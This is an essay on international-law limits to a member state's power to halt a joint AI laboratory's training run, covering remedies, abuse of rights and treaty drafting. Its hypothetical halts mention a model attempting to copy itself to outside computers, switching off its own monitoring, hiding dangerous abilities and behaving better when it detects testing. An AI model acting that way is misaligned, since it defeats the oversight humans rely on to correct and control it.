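The International Law Commission's articles in the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out what a state must do after it breaks an obligation. It must stop the wrongful act if the act is continuing, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation can be restitution, which restores the earlier situation; compensation for financial loss; or satisfaction, such as an apology or a tribunal's declaration that the state acted unlawfully.

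All of this requires a broken obligation, such as a duty to support approved runs. If no obligation was broken, the eight might win only a ruling that the halt had no legal effect.

Cessation would mean an order to lift the halt. The arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* case held in 1990 that such an order makes sense only if the wrongful act is still going on and the rule it breaks is still in force. French agents had sunk a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, and France had agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years but removed them early. According to the United Nations, New Zealand asked for their return to the island, but the arbitrators refused because the three-year term had already expired. By the same reasoning, if the members' approval for a training run expired during the arbitration, the arbitrators could not order the halting member to resume the run.

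Restitution might undo what the member gained from the halt, though it cannot return lost time. The Permanent Court said in 1928, at a later stage of the Chorzów factory dispute, that reparation must as far as possible "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". If the eight had agreed to raise the member's share of the profits from 5 to 8 per cent to end the halt, they could ask the arbitrators to restore the original division. Such an order would deter states from using halts to bargain better than a declaration alone. The member would answer that the eight had freely agreed to the new terms, and arbitrators might hesitate to cancel an agreement between governments.

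The eight could also ask the member to promise not to do it again. In *LaGrand*, Germany obtained little beyond the assurances the United States had already offered. The ICJ refused a comparable order against Greece because it presumed Greece's good faith.

As the United Nations points out, WTO dispute settlement concentrates on ending a measure rather than repairing past harm. After losing US–Shrimp, the United States changed its turtle guidelines but owed nothing for the shrimp it had turned away. WTO tribunals could therefore develop demanding tests of fair treatment without making states pay large sums. The same tests would be much harsher on a Laboratory member that had to pay for every day it had failed them.

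### Interim orders

An interim order protects the parties' rights until a tribunal decides the case. The ICJ will make one if it appears to have jurisdiction, the right claimed is plausible, and there is an urgent risk of harm that a later judgment could not repair.

The International Court of Justice can act quickly. In March 1999 it ordered the United States to delay Walter LaGrand's execution one day after Germany applied. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion less than three weeks after Ukraine filed its case. Arizona executed LaGrand anyway, and Russia continued the war. The Court held in 2001 that its interim orders are binding, but it cannot enforce them itself. The order against Russia also depended on claims that the Court later decided it had no jurisdiction to hear.

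The Laboratory would probably have to wait longer, because the model clause provides for arbitration and nobody could make an order until the parties had appointed arbitrators after the halt began.

The $10 million a day is not enough to justify an interim order, since the halting member could repay it later. The eight would do better to argue that they might permanently lose their lead over a rival. But if the halting member is right about the danger, restarting the run could cause harm that is also irreparable and much worse. Arbitrators with only a few days to read the papers should be very reluctant to order a restart. They could more safely order the halting member to let the other members' engineers run tests, and order everyone to preserve the test records and the half-trained model.

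### Judgments take longer than training runs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the longest training run worth doing lasts about 8.6 months, with a likely range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to wait and use improved chips and methods. Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027.

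The table shows how long some of the cases already discussed took. They are not a representative sample.

| Case | Period | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Lac Lanoux | From the last talks in March 1956 to the award in November 1957 | 20 months |
| *Ukraine v. Russia* | From the application in February 2022 to the ruling on jurisdiction in February 2024 | 23 months |
| US–Shrimp | From the complaint in October 1996 to the appeal ruling in October 1998 | 24 months |
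| Greece and the Interim Accord | From the application in November 2008 to the judgment in December 2011 | 37 months |
| The Danube dams | From the special agreement in April 1993 to the judgment in September 1997 | 53 months |
| The Paris embassy | From the application in June 2016 to the judgment in December 2020 | 54 months |

Even the quickest case took more than twice as long as an 8.6-month run, and longer than the top of Epoch AI's range. Arbitrators would therefore usually rule on a halt after the Laboratory had finished or abandoned the run. Special deadlines could shorten the process, but without them the main practical question would be money.

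### An illustrative award

Suppose a member halts a run over a suspected security fault. On day 30 the engineers repair the fault, and the member's own experts confirm that the repair works. The member keeps the run stopped for another 90 days while it negotiates for a larger share of the profits. Throughout those 90 days, 60 per cent of the chips do other useful work. The member owns 5 per cent of the Laboratory, and the other eight members own the rest.

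| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the days after the repair | 90 days × $10 million | $900 million |
| Less the value of other work | 40% of $900 million | $360 million |
| Less the halting member's own share | 95% of $360 million | $342 million |

The award excludes the first thirty days because the member had a genuine safety concern during that time. The final figure works out at $3.8 million for each unjustified day.

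The member would first deny that it had broken any obligation. If that failed, it would dispute the date from which the halt was unjustified. It might argue that a repair takes time to test and that the concern lasted until day 50, which would leave seventy unjustified days and reduce the award to $266 million. This argument would be sensible if the member had spent those twenty days testing the repair, but weak if it had spent them discussing profits.

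The member could also dispute causation. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* (Oyarzábal, 2026) explains that the ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the injury. If a power failure would have stopped the run for ten of the ninety days anyway, the member could ask for compensation to be reduced by $38 million. It would also resist any claim for profits the delayed model might have earned. Nobody knows what an unfinished model will be worth, and the eight might recover the same loss twice if they claimed both those profits and the cost of the idle computers.

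Both sides could dispute the deduction for other work more easily than any other figure. In the Danube case, the ICJ accepted that an injured state cannot recover losses it could have avoided by reasonable measures. The member might argue that the Laboratory could have found work for 80 per cent of the chips, which would halve the award to $171 million. The eight might argue that the other work was worth only half as much as training, which would cut the deduction from 60 to 30 per cent and raise the award to about $599 million.

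The member could also argue that the eight had no right to claim the money. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the ICJ held that Belgium could not sue Spain over losses Belgian shareholders suffered through harm to a Canadian company. If the Laboratory is a separate legal body that pays for its own computers, the loss may belong to the Laboratory, and the arbitration clause does not clearly let the Laboratory bring a claim. If the Laboratory could claim, the member would pay it the full $360 million and, as a 5 per cent owner, indirectly get $18 million back, so its net cost would still be $342 million.

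Interest at an assumed simple rate of 5 per cent would add about $51 million over three years of proceedings. Oyarzábal stresses that interest is not automatic and can exceed the original loss. In one investment case against Costa Rica, the award for a property worth $4.15 million came to about $16 million after twenty-two years.

The rules for calculating compensation may become clearer. The International Law Commission's *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2025) reports that the Commission added the subject to its programme that year. Oyarzábal, one of its members, supports a safeguard against crippling awards and warns that the risk of large awards can discourage governments from taking legitimate measures in the public interest. His warning concerns investment disputes, but it applies with more force to a safety halt. In this example, an award would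 raise the halting member's share of the cost of the extra ninety days from $18 million to the full $360 million. The prospect of paying that much strongly deters a dishonest halt, but it may also deter an honest member that doubts whether arbitrators will believe it.

### What money cannot restore

Compensation would repay the members for idle computers but would not return the Laboratory to the position it held when the run stopped. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. At that rate, this capacity would grow by about a quarter during the ninety unjustified days. If the Laboratory had been slightly ahead of its rivals, it might restart behind them, and $342 million paid three years later would not restore its lead. Arbitrators could not add a punishment, because compensation between states covers only the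 loss.

Money is also a poor remedy for the opposite mistake, lifting a halt too early. If the threat of an award led a member to do this and the finished model then caused a serious accident, a refund of the arbitration costs would be worth very little.

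## Five hypothetical AI halts judged by the legal tests

Suppose that arbitrators have jurisdiction over a halt, and that an abusive halt is a breach because the Laboratory's agreement obliges members to support approved runs. The arbitrators still have to decide which halts are abusive. The five halts below are invented, and all of them rely on the model clause. The countries come from Forethought's list of founders, and the match between country and conduct is arbitrary.

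1. Canada misreads a safety evaluation. The evaluation lists forty attempts by the model to copy itself to outside computers, and Canada's engineers overlook a note explaining that the testers had told it to try. Canada finds the mistake on the sixth day and lifts the halt, which has cost $60 million.
2. Germany halts a run because outside contractors can copy the model's weights. The danger is real, and the repair takes the full twenty days of the halt. Germany is also resisting a rise in its budget contribution, and an internal memo notes that the halt will strengthen its position.
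3. South Korea halts a run for twenty-five days, citing unexplained behaviour in tests. It lifts the halt on the day one of its companies wins a contract to supply the Laboratory's chips. Nobody has changed the run or tested the model again.
4. The Netherlands halts a run in Britain, its rival to host the next data centre, because the model can switch off its own monitoring. A similar model with the same fault continues training at a Dutch site.
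5. Australia halts a run because a test suggests that the model is hiding dangerous abilities. On day 10 the Laboratory sends results that answer this concern. Australia refuses to look at them, and the halt lasts sixty days.

### The results under each test

The intent test is whether a member knew that it was misusing its power. Taylor (1972), in *The Content of the Rule Against Abuse of Rights in International Law*, argues that bad faith is essentially a mismatch between the reason a state gives and its actual reason. The improper-purpose test is whether the member was pursuing something other than safety, even if it believed that the clause allowed this.

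A halt passes the plausibility test, from the dispute over Russia's transit bans, if the member explained its concern and the halt could conceivably help. It passes the reasonableness test, from *Whaling in the Antarctic*, if its form and length suited its stated aim. The US–Shrimp questions are whether the member treated similar runs alike, talked to its partners, accepted equally good solutions and gave reasons.

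The table applies each test on its own.

| Halt | Intent | Improper purpose | Plausibility | Reasonableness | US–Shrimp questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: misread evaluation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if it checked promptly | Passes if it shared its reasons |
| Germany: real concern and budget dispute | Passes | Depends on how much the budget mattered | Passes | Passes | Passes if it would accept any sound repair |
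| South Korea: chip contract | Fails | Fails | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| Netherlands: rival's run only | Unclear | Unclear | Passes | Doubtful | Fails unless the sites differ |
| Australia: ignored results | Passes at first, then unclear | Passes | Passes at first, then fails | Fails once it has had time to check the results | Fails once it has had time to check the results |

Under the model clause, arbitrators would probably ask both whether the member was honest and whether its concern was plausible. On that basis, they could probably condemn South Korea's halt and the later weeks of Australia's, but probably not Canada's or Germany's. They could rule either way on the Dutch halt, depending on how the Netherlands explains the difference between the two sites.

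The tests disagree most about South Korea and Australia. A test of plausibility alone would allow South Korea's halt, the most dishonest of the five, because unexplained behaviour is a sensible reason to stop a run. An intent test might miss Australia's halt, which continued for weeks after the reason for it had gone, because Australia may never have lied.

### The halt that ended with a chip contract

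South Korea never demanded the contract, so the other eight members would have to infer the purpose of its halt from the timing. Taylor derives a method for this from Judge Anzilotti's 1939 dissent, the source of Cheng's example about leaving a treaty. Arbitrators would ask whether any reasonable state would have acted at that moment without the improper aim. A state worried about unexplained behaviour would want an explanation before it let the run continue, but South Korea lifted its halt without one.

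Who benefits from a state's action can also be evidence of abuse. Taylor recounts a 1929 award over land that Cuban authorities had taken from its owner, Smith. The day after a court issued a preliminary order, 150 men arrived and tore down all the buildings. The authorities promptly handed the land to a local man they were on good terms with, who wanted it for an amusement park. The arbitrator upheld Smith's claim that the government had abused its rights.

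South Korea's best answer is that the contract provided the repair, because the new chips had controls that would prevent the behaviour. It would have to show that the chips were relevant to the fault and that it would have accepted equally good chips from another country. Even then, the date would weaken its argument, because nobody could have installed the chips on the day the company won the contract.

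The result might also depend on whether the arbitrators began by presuming good faith. When the European Court of Human Rights looked for hidden purposes, it used to presume that governments had acted in good faith. According to its guide to the case law, updated in February 2026, it now tries to assess the purpose objectively. The ICJ still presumes good faith and requires compelling evidence of abuse. The timing, the company's gain and the lack of any new test would together probably meet even the ICJ's standard, but the timing alone would not.

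### The halt of a rival's run

The model clause doesn't forbid discrimination, so the Dutch decision to stop only the British run matters mainly as evidence of motive. Taylor warns that tribunals expect something rather exceptional before they call a difference in treatment wrongful, since most government decisions help some people and harm others. The tribunal in the *El Triunfo* case against El Salvador was persuaded because the government had taken only an American's property and its relations with the United States at the time suggested that nationality was the reason. The eight have similar facts here, because the Netherlands stopped only the British run while competing with Britain for a data centre.

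A 1925 award is more useful to them because the tribunal inferred bad faith from the unequal use of an ordinary government power. Chile was administering Tacna-Arica, a territory it disputed with Peru, until the inhabitants could vote on which country to join. According to Taylor, Chile routinely conscripted young Peruvians, in circumstances that drove Peruvians out before the vote. The tribunal found that this was bad faith, but it rejected the separate accusation that Chile had artificially encouraged Chileans to move in, because it saw no measures beyond the normal development of the provinces.

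The Netherlands could rebut the inference by giving a safety reason. For example, the Dutch site might have no internet connection, or the Dutch run might be a month away from the stage where the fault becomes dangerous. If the Netherlands' only reason was that it trusted its own engineers more, arbitrators would want to know whether the British site had a worse record.

Winning on this point might not restart the British run. The Netherlands could remove the inequality by halting its own run too, and the Laboratory would then lose a second run. The Netherlands would probably not do this if it had never thought the fault serious, so the eight might learn more from its response to the complaint than from its original explanation.

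### The results that Australia would not read

A trade dispute over palm oil resembles Australia's case. The European Union decided to stop counting palm oil biofuel as renewable, because growing the crop can push other farming into forests. Malaysia complained, and in 2024 a WTO panel accepted that the measure was necessary to protect life or health. But the panel found that the EU had administered the measure in an arbitrary or unjustifiable way, partly because the EU had not reviewed in time the data used to decide which biofuels were high-risk. According to the WTO Center, a trade research body in Taiwan, the EU and Malaysia agreed on 1 January 2026 as the deadline for compliance.

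The EU therefore had a good reason for its measure but still lost on this point because it had not kept its evidence up to date. But the ruling, like US–Shrimp, applied express wording against discrimination, which the model clause lacks, so the eight need an argument based on the clause itself.

They could start with the word "considers". In the *Norwegian Loans* case of 1957, Judge Read examined a French declaration that kept disputes out of the ICJ if France understood them to be domestic matters. According to Taylor, Read reasoned from the word "understanding" that the state must actually have considered the matter domestic, in good faith, and that it must have been reasonably possible to do so. By the same reasoning, a member that refuses to look at new evidence has stopped considering whether the run is dangerous.

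Australia would answer that the clause requires it to consider the risk only when it suspends a run, and that it did so on the first day. The text allows this reading, but it would let a member keep a run stopped for years on the basis of a single assessment, which the founders are unlikely to have wanted. The ECHR's approach to continuing measures also counts against this reading, because the lawful purpose must remain the chief one for as long as the measure lasts.

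Australia would still be entitled to some time to check the results. If its engineers needed ten days, the halt would become unjustified on day 20, and the remaining forty days would cost $400 million. A member that checked the results and honestly remained unconvinced would be in a much stronger position, even if most of the Laboratory's engineers disagreed.

### How much a bad motive matters

Germany had a genuine safety concern and also wanted leverage over the budget. Whether its halt was abusive depends on how much the legal test requires the bad motive to have influenced the decision.

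The strictest answer is that any improper motive is enough. One member of the palm oil panel came close to this view. The Jakarta Post's *WTO backs EU in deforestation case against Malaysia* (2024) reports that the panel rejected Malaysia's main claims by two votes to one. The dissenting panelist objected, among other things, that the EU measure's objective was not "exclusively" legitimate, and called the measure a disguised restriction on trade. In a submission on Indonesia's parallel complaint, the office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued that a related rule, which requires any harm to imports to come "exclusively" from legitimate distinctions, had no basis in the treaty's text.

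This standard would work poorly for a safety power, because Germany would lose over a single memo and members would learn to stop writing memos.

The most lenient standard condemns a halt only if the bad motive was the only one. Taylor suggests a similar standard for expropriation, where he would condemn discrimination only if it almost completely excluded the needs of the community. Under this standard, a member that wanted money could avoid a finding of abuse by pointing to any real fault, however small.

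Between these extremes, arbitrators could ask which motive was the main one. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia*, the Georgian news site Agenda.ge reports, Merabishvili complained that the chief prosecutor had used his detention to pressure him for information about unrelated cases. The ECHR's *Other Convention provisions*, part of an overview of its 2017 cases, describes how the court considered whether a lawful purpose cures an unlawful one, whether the mere presence of an unlawful one is a violation, or whether the answer lies somewhere between. The court chose to ask which purpose was predominant, meaning the one that "truly actuated" the authorities.

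It can be very hard to prove which purpose predominated. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers describes a case about a man who had worked with the Russian human rights group Memorial. Judge Hüseynov was convinced that the authorities wanted to punish the man for that work as well as to pursue a legitimate prosecution, but he found no violation because the evidence did not establish which aim predominated. The ECHR also considers how reprehensible the hidden purpose is, and haggling over a budget is much less serious than silencing a critic.

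Arbitrators could also ask whether the bad motive was decisive. Taylor requires the abuse to have led to the act in some way. He gives the example of Chuinard, whose job at the European physics laboratory CERN was abolished. This permanently reduced the staff, but by Taylor's account it would not have happened if the director had not wanted to dismiss Chuinard. Chuinard still lost, because he had refused a suitable alternative job that CERN offered him.

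A state's main motive for a halt can differ from the motive that decides it. Suppose Germany cared mostly about the risk of stolen weights, but would have waited a week for a second opinion if there had been no budget dispute. Safety was its main motive, but it halted the run that week because of the budget dispute. Now suppose Germany cared mostly about the budget, but would have halted the run over the contractors anyway. That halt would fail a test of the main motive, even though an honest country would have stopped the run on the same day.

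In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the ICJ (2014) avoided ranking motives by holding that the research objectives "alone must be sufficient to justify the programme". Under that test, all twenty days of Germany's halt would be lawful, because the repair took twenty days. If Germany had kept the run stopped for ten more days while it negotiated over the budget, those ten days would have been unjustified and would have cost $100 million.

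This is probably the best approach for the Laboratory. Arbitrators can establish how long a repair takes more easily than they can judge a cabinet's motives, and they would never punish a member for a halt that the danger alone justified. The approach also partly answers an objection Basaran describes, that examining the motives of states that hold rights makes the law less reliable.

Because of the words "where it considers", arbitrators could not decide for themselves how dangerous the contractors' access was. They could ask whether Germany considered the danger serious enough for a halt, and check the answer against its past behaviour. If Germany had known about the contractors for a year and objected only in the week of the budget talks, it probably hadn't considered the risk serious.

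A member could still exploit this by waiting until the budget talks to raise a fault, because large computer systems usually have one. Doing this repeatedly would help to expose the member, since the ECHR treats a pattern of misuse as a sign that the hidden purpose predominates, but a member that did it only once would probably get away with it.

### Honest mistakes and honest disagreement

Canada's mistake is the easier kind to judge, because everyone agrees afterwards that it was a mistake. The model clause depends on what Canada considered, and Canada sincerely considered the run dangerous. It also corrected itself within a week. If Canada could instead have settled the matter with one telephone call to the testers but waited a month to make it, it would fail a reasonableness test for most of that month, and its concern would become less plausible each day it didn't call.

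The harder case is one where nobody can show who is mistaken. Suppose the evaluation shows that the model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, and Canada reads this result correctly. Some engineers think the model is deceiving them, while others think it has picked up a harmless habit from its training data. No available test can settle the question.

The ICJ faced a disagreement of this kind in the whaling case. Experts disputed whether scientists could reliably tell a whale's age from its ear plugs, and whether the contents of its stomach were still worth studying. The judges treated this as a matter of scientific opinion and found no basis for calling the killing of whales unreasonable in itself. They were more critical of Japan's preparation. When a judge asked what Japan had done to study non-lethal methods, Japan produced a one-page summary of other people's views from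 1997 and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after the programme began. The Court found no evidence that Japan had examined whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on non-lethal methods.

Arbitrators could treat Canada in the same way. They could ask whether Canada had considered lesser measures, such as continuing the run with closer monitoring, without deciding whether the model was deceptive. Near the end of the whaling hearings, Japan itself accepted that a state's decision should rest on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence". Support from a respectable minority of experts would meet that standard.

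*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* argues that even this went too far, because evaluating the design of a research programme was a job for the whaling commission's scientific committee and not for the Court. The objection has less force under the model clause, which names no scientific body, so the arbitrators would have nobody to leave the question to.

A standard that respectable minorities can meet may be too generous for AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that they accept as possible but cannot measure, and risks whose existence they dispute. They place human extinction from AI among the disputed risks. They also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A member that wanted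 to stop every run permanently could therefore easily find respectable scientists to cite.

Such a member might be sincere, and its belief would fit the words of the clause, because it thinks continuing any run creates a serious safety risk. Arbitrators should probably still require a concern about the particular run. The clause refers to "continuing the run", and the founders knew about the general danger when they agreed to build AI together. If one of them has changed its mind about AI as a whole, it can try to leave or renegotiate. Halting every run would end the project for the other eight. This answer is uncomfortable because the general fear could turn out to be right.

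### The defence that states must reduce AI risk

A halting member might even argue that international law required it to act. Druzin and colleagues provide the argument, although they are writing about regulation rather than joint projects. They treat the precautionary principle, which Hungary wanted the ICJ to apply in the Danube case, as a general principle of international law. They also argue that the right to life obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. From these two premises, they conclude that states have a legal duty to mitigate the risk of extinction from AI.

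The argument's weak point is the precautionary principle, whose legal status is unsettled. If it is not a general principle, the argument depends on the right to life alone, and a tribunal would have to extend that right to a danger whose existence scientists dispute.

Even if the duty exists, it is a duty to regulate, which a government could meet through licensing, testing or better security without stopping a particular run. The duty could still influence how arbitrators read the model clause, because Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of other rules that bind the parties. Arbitrators might then be more willing to accept an uncertain danger as a "serious safety risk". This would help Canada only a little in the dispute over deception, because the word "risk" already covers uncertain dangers.

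Canada could make better use of the warning by Druzin and colleagues that an advanced system might conceal its abilities, copy itself across the internet or disable its own kill switch. If so, a member that waits for firm evidence may order a halt too late to stop the system. This gives arbitrators a practical reason to accept weaker evidence from a member that acts early, whether or not any duty to regulate exists.

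The defence would not help South Korea. Either the unexplained behaviour was dangerous, and South Korea neglected its duty by letting the run continue after a chip contract, or it was not dangerous and there was nothing to prevent. The Netherlands would have to explain why the duty did not apply to its own run. Australia could hardly claim to be managing a risk while refusing to find out whether it still existed.

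The other eight could also use the argument against an honest member. Druzin and colleagues quote critics of the precautionary principle who complain that it can forbid both action and inaction. If a halt lets a less careful developer outside the Laboratory reach dangerous abilities first, the halt may increase the risk of catastrophe. Arbitrators would then have to compare two uncertain dangers, and the model clause gives them no better basis for deciding than the halting member's own judgement.

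## Writing the limit into the agreement

The founders could settle some of these arguments in advance by writing down what makes a halt abusive and who decides. Two arms control treaties already contain similar provisions for inspections. Like a halt, an inspection can be started by one state because of a suspicion that may be mistaken or invented.

### Inspection treaties with a finding of abuse

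The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The requesting state must explain its concern and refrain from unfounded requests, with "care being taken to avoid abuse". It sends the request to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, and to the Director-General, who must notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Council's discussions may not delay the inspection.

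The Council can deal with abuse both before and after an inspection. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, it can cancel the inspection if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in that decision. After an inspection, the Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether that state should bear some of the cost. Both states may take part in this review.

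As of July 2025, the Council had never had occasion to use either power. No state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which administers the convention. The OPCW had instead carried out less formal missions in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In November 2026 its Director-General told members that some states had used Article IX to ask for an explanation of reports about chemical weapons in Sudan, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). This is a milder step than requesting a challenge inspection.

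Article IV of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty makes inspections harder to start. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members of that treaty's Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' commentary *Article IV* describes this rule as a compromise between negotiators who wanted inspections to proceed unless the Council voted against them and others who wanted the Council to approve each one first.

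The penalties are also heavier. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections and to sit on the Council. It can impose these penalties without the full membership's approval.

No state can use these powers yet, because the treaty is not in force. In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026). But several states that must ratify the treaty before it can take effect have not done so (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026). The United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify it, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights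 nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

The two treaties therefore offer wording but no experience of how it works, and some of that wording would suit a halt badly. If a council wrongly cancels an inspection, the requesting state can ask again the following week, but after a wrongly cancelled halt the run continues and may do irreversible harm before anyone can correct the mistake. Suspending a member's right to halt is risky too, because that member might be the first to notice the next danger. Reducing its share of the profits for a year would be a safer penalty.

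The three-quarters voting rule would also be harder to meet in a small organisation. Three-quarters of the Laboratory's nine members means seven votes. If neither the halting state nor the state hosting the run could vote, the other seven would have to be unanimous, so one ally could protect the halting state. Voting by equity, as Forethought proposes for other decisions, would be worse, because the United States could then reach a simple-majority finding of abuse on its own against any member that used its switch.

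### What MIRI's draft borrows

Scher and colleagues state that Article XI of their draft, on disputes, borrows from Articles IX, XII and XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies gives the same explanation alongside its own version of the text. The draft gives a state five days to explain a suspicious situation, instead of the convention's ten, because AI developments can spread quickly.

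Article XI of the draft limits inspections in advance rather than adopting the provision for finding that a state abused its right to request one. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and no party has to accept more than twenty a year on its territory. The United States or China could therefore block a justified inspection of its own sites as easily as an abusive one.

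The draft has more safeguards against the misuse of what it calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes to stop someone building superintelligence. Article XI expressly lets a party complain about such misuse. Article XII forbids states from using these actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims. The Council reviews each action and can require extra monitoring or call for sanctions if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. The draft has no comparable safeguards against misuse of the Council's own power to disable chips remotely.

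One of these safeguards would suit a halt clause well. It requires a state that takes a Protective Action to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. A Laboratory member could issue a similar statement within a day of a halt without delaying the halt. If the member promised to lift the halt once engineers had repaired a named fault, arbitrators could compare that promise with what the member did after the repair.

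### Four ways to write the clause

The founders have roughly four options. The first sample sentence is the halt right already in the model clause, and each of the others would add to it.

| Choice | Sample text |
|---|---|
| Silence about abuse | Any founding member may suspend a training run of the Laboratory where it considers that continuing the run creates a serious safety risk. |
| Conduct rule | No member shall use a suspension to discriminate arbitrarily between runs that present the same risk, or as a disguised means of gaining an advantage unrelated to safety. |
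| Finding of abuse | Within sixty days of the end of a suspension, the Review Board may find, by the votes of at least six of the other eight members, that the suspending member abused its right, and may order it to pay some or all of the cost. |
| No review | No court, tribunal or organ of the Laboratory may review a member's decision to suspend a training run. |

Leaving the limit out of the agreement is the easiest choice to negotiate, because each founder can sign believing that its own reading is correct. Arbitrators would then have to derive the limit from good faith, and a cautious member could not be sure of its position until the first case had been decided. If the agreement also contained no duty to support approved runs, the other eight members might prove that a halt was dishonest and still recover nothing.

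A conduct rule modelled on the chapeau would solve that problem, since an abusive halt would breach the rule itself. Including the rule would also remove the objection that founders who wanted a limit would have written one. But it could put honest members in breach, because a government that halts a run in a hurry may act as unevenly and rigidly as the United States did in US–Shrimp.

A conduct rule should also specify whether a member must consult its partners before halting a run. Article IX of the chemical convention encourages states to clarify their doubts with each other before requesting a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that states must exhaust consultation first, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The European Union replied that the negotiators had deliberately softened the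 text from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". The Laboratory's founders could avoid this dispute by adding that a member may halt first and consult afterwards.

A finding of abuse by a treaty body would come much sooner than an arbitral award. The sample text follows the chemical convention in letting member states vote, but this creates a conflict of interest that the convention largely avoids. Most of the 41 states on the convention's Council would have no direct stake in a particular inspection. In the Laboratory, all eight voters would have lost money through the halt and would benefit from an order to repay it. Outside experts with fixed terms would make a more credible board.

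The board would also need secure funding. In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its contributions (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A Laboratory member that expected to lose a case could put similar pressure on the board by withholding its dues, unless the founders had set the board's money aside at the start.

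Excluding review would give a cautious member the most certainty, and it is close to what the United States wants for security measures at the WTO. A tribunal might still have to decide whether the clause applied, for instance if a member shut down a model already in use.

### Whether states can contract out of good faith

States can exclude a tribunal by withholding consent, but it is less clear that they can exclude the duty of good faith. Several articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties apply unless the treaty provides otherwise, but Article 26, which requires parties to perform treaties in good faith, has no such qualification.

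That wording is not conclusive. States can generally agree to depart from a customary rule among themselves unless the rule is peremptory, meaning that international law allows no exceptions to it. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory rules does not include good faith, but the list was not meant to be complete.

A better argument is that a general exclusion would defeat the agreement. If the founders wrote that nobody had to perform the agreement in good faith, a member that had promised computers could deliver broken ones and claim to have kept its word. Every other promise would lose most of its value. Arbitrators would try hard to interpret such a clause differently.

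But the founders can decide what the halt power is for. They could write that a member may halt a run "for any reason, including to obtain better terms". A member that openly held out for a larger share of the profits would then be using the power as its partners had agreed, and good faith would hardly restrict it. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American sales law, similarly doesn't let the parties to a contract disclaim good faith, but they may set the standards for measuring it unless those standards are manifestly unreasonable. International law probably leads to much the same result.

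Even with that wording, a member that lied would take a legal risk. Suppose a member used forged test results to halt a run, and its partners signed a new treaty on profits to get it restarted. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state induced to conclude a treaty by another state's fraud may invoke that fraud to invalidate its consent. The partners could therefore challenge the new treaty without proving that the halt was an abuse of right.

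If the founders kept the duty of good faith but excluded review by arbitrators, they might protect a halting member from an adverse ruling. But the state hosting the computers could still decide for itself that the halt was dishonest and try to restart the run.

### Whether review would deter honest halts

Founders who are mainly worried about accidents have a good reason to want no review. A member that owns 5 per cent of the Laboratory would bear $15 million of the $300 million cost of a thirty-day halt. If arbitrators could make it pay the other $285 million, and it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they would wrongly rule against an honest halt, its expected cost would rise by $28.5 million to $43.5 million.

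That could change its decision. Suppose a serious accident would cost this member $15 billion, and the halt would prevent it. Without review, a member weighing only expected cost would halt the run if it thought the chance of an accident was above 1 in 1,000. With review, it would halt only if it thought the chance was above about 1 in 345. The member would also be paying for a benefit that went mostly to others, since nobody rewards a state for preventing an accident.

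Founders mainly worried about leverage can use the same figures. If the member invents a risk and its partners give it concessions worth $200 million to end the halt, it makes $185 million after paying its share of the cost. Without review, it could do the same the next year.

Such halts would eventually make the Laboratory less safe as well. Members that expected blackmail would distrust genuine warnings, and might keep copies of unfinished models at sites where no other member could halt them. A halt power that everyone had learned to bypass would be useless in an emergency. This is the best reply to the view that safety requires complete freedom to halt.

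No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the chemical convention, which provides for findings of abuse. This may not show that review deters honest states, because fear of such a finding is not among the reasons Greengarden gives for their reluctance. Greengarden notes instead that the other state might retaliate with its own request, that inspectors who found nothing might appear to clear a guilty state, and that the requesting state might have to reveal its intelligence sources. This last concern is one explanation for why the United States accused Iran of making chemical weapons in 2000 but never asked for an inspection. The penalty for abuse would in any case be small compared with $285 million.

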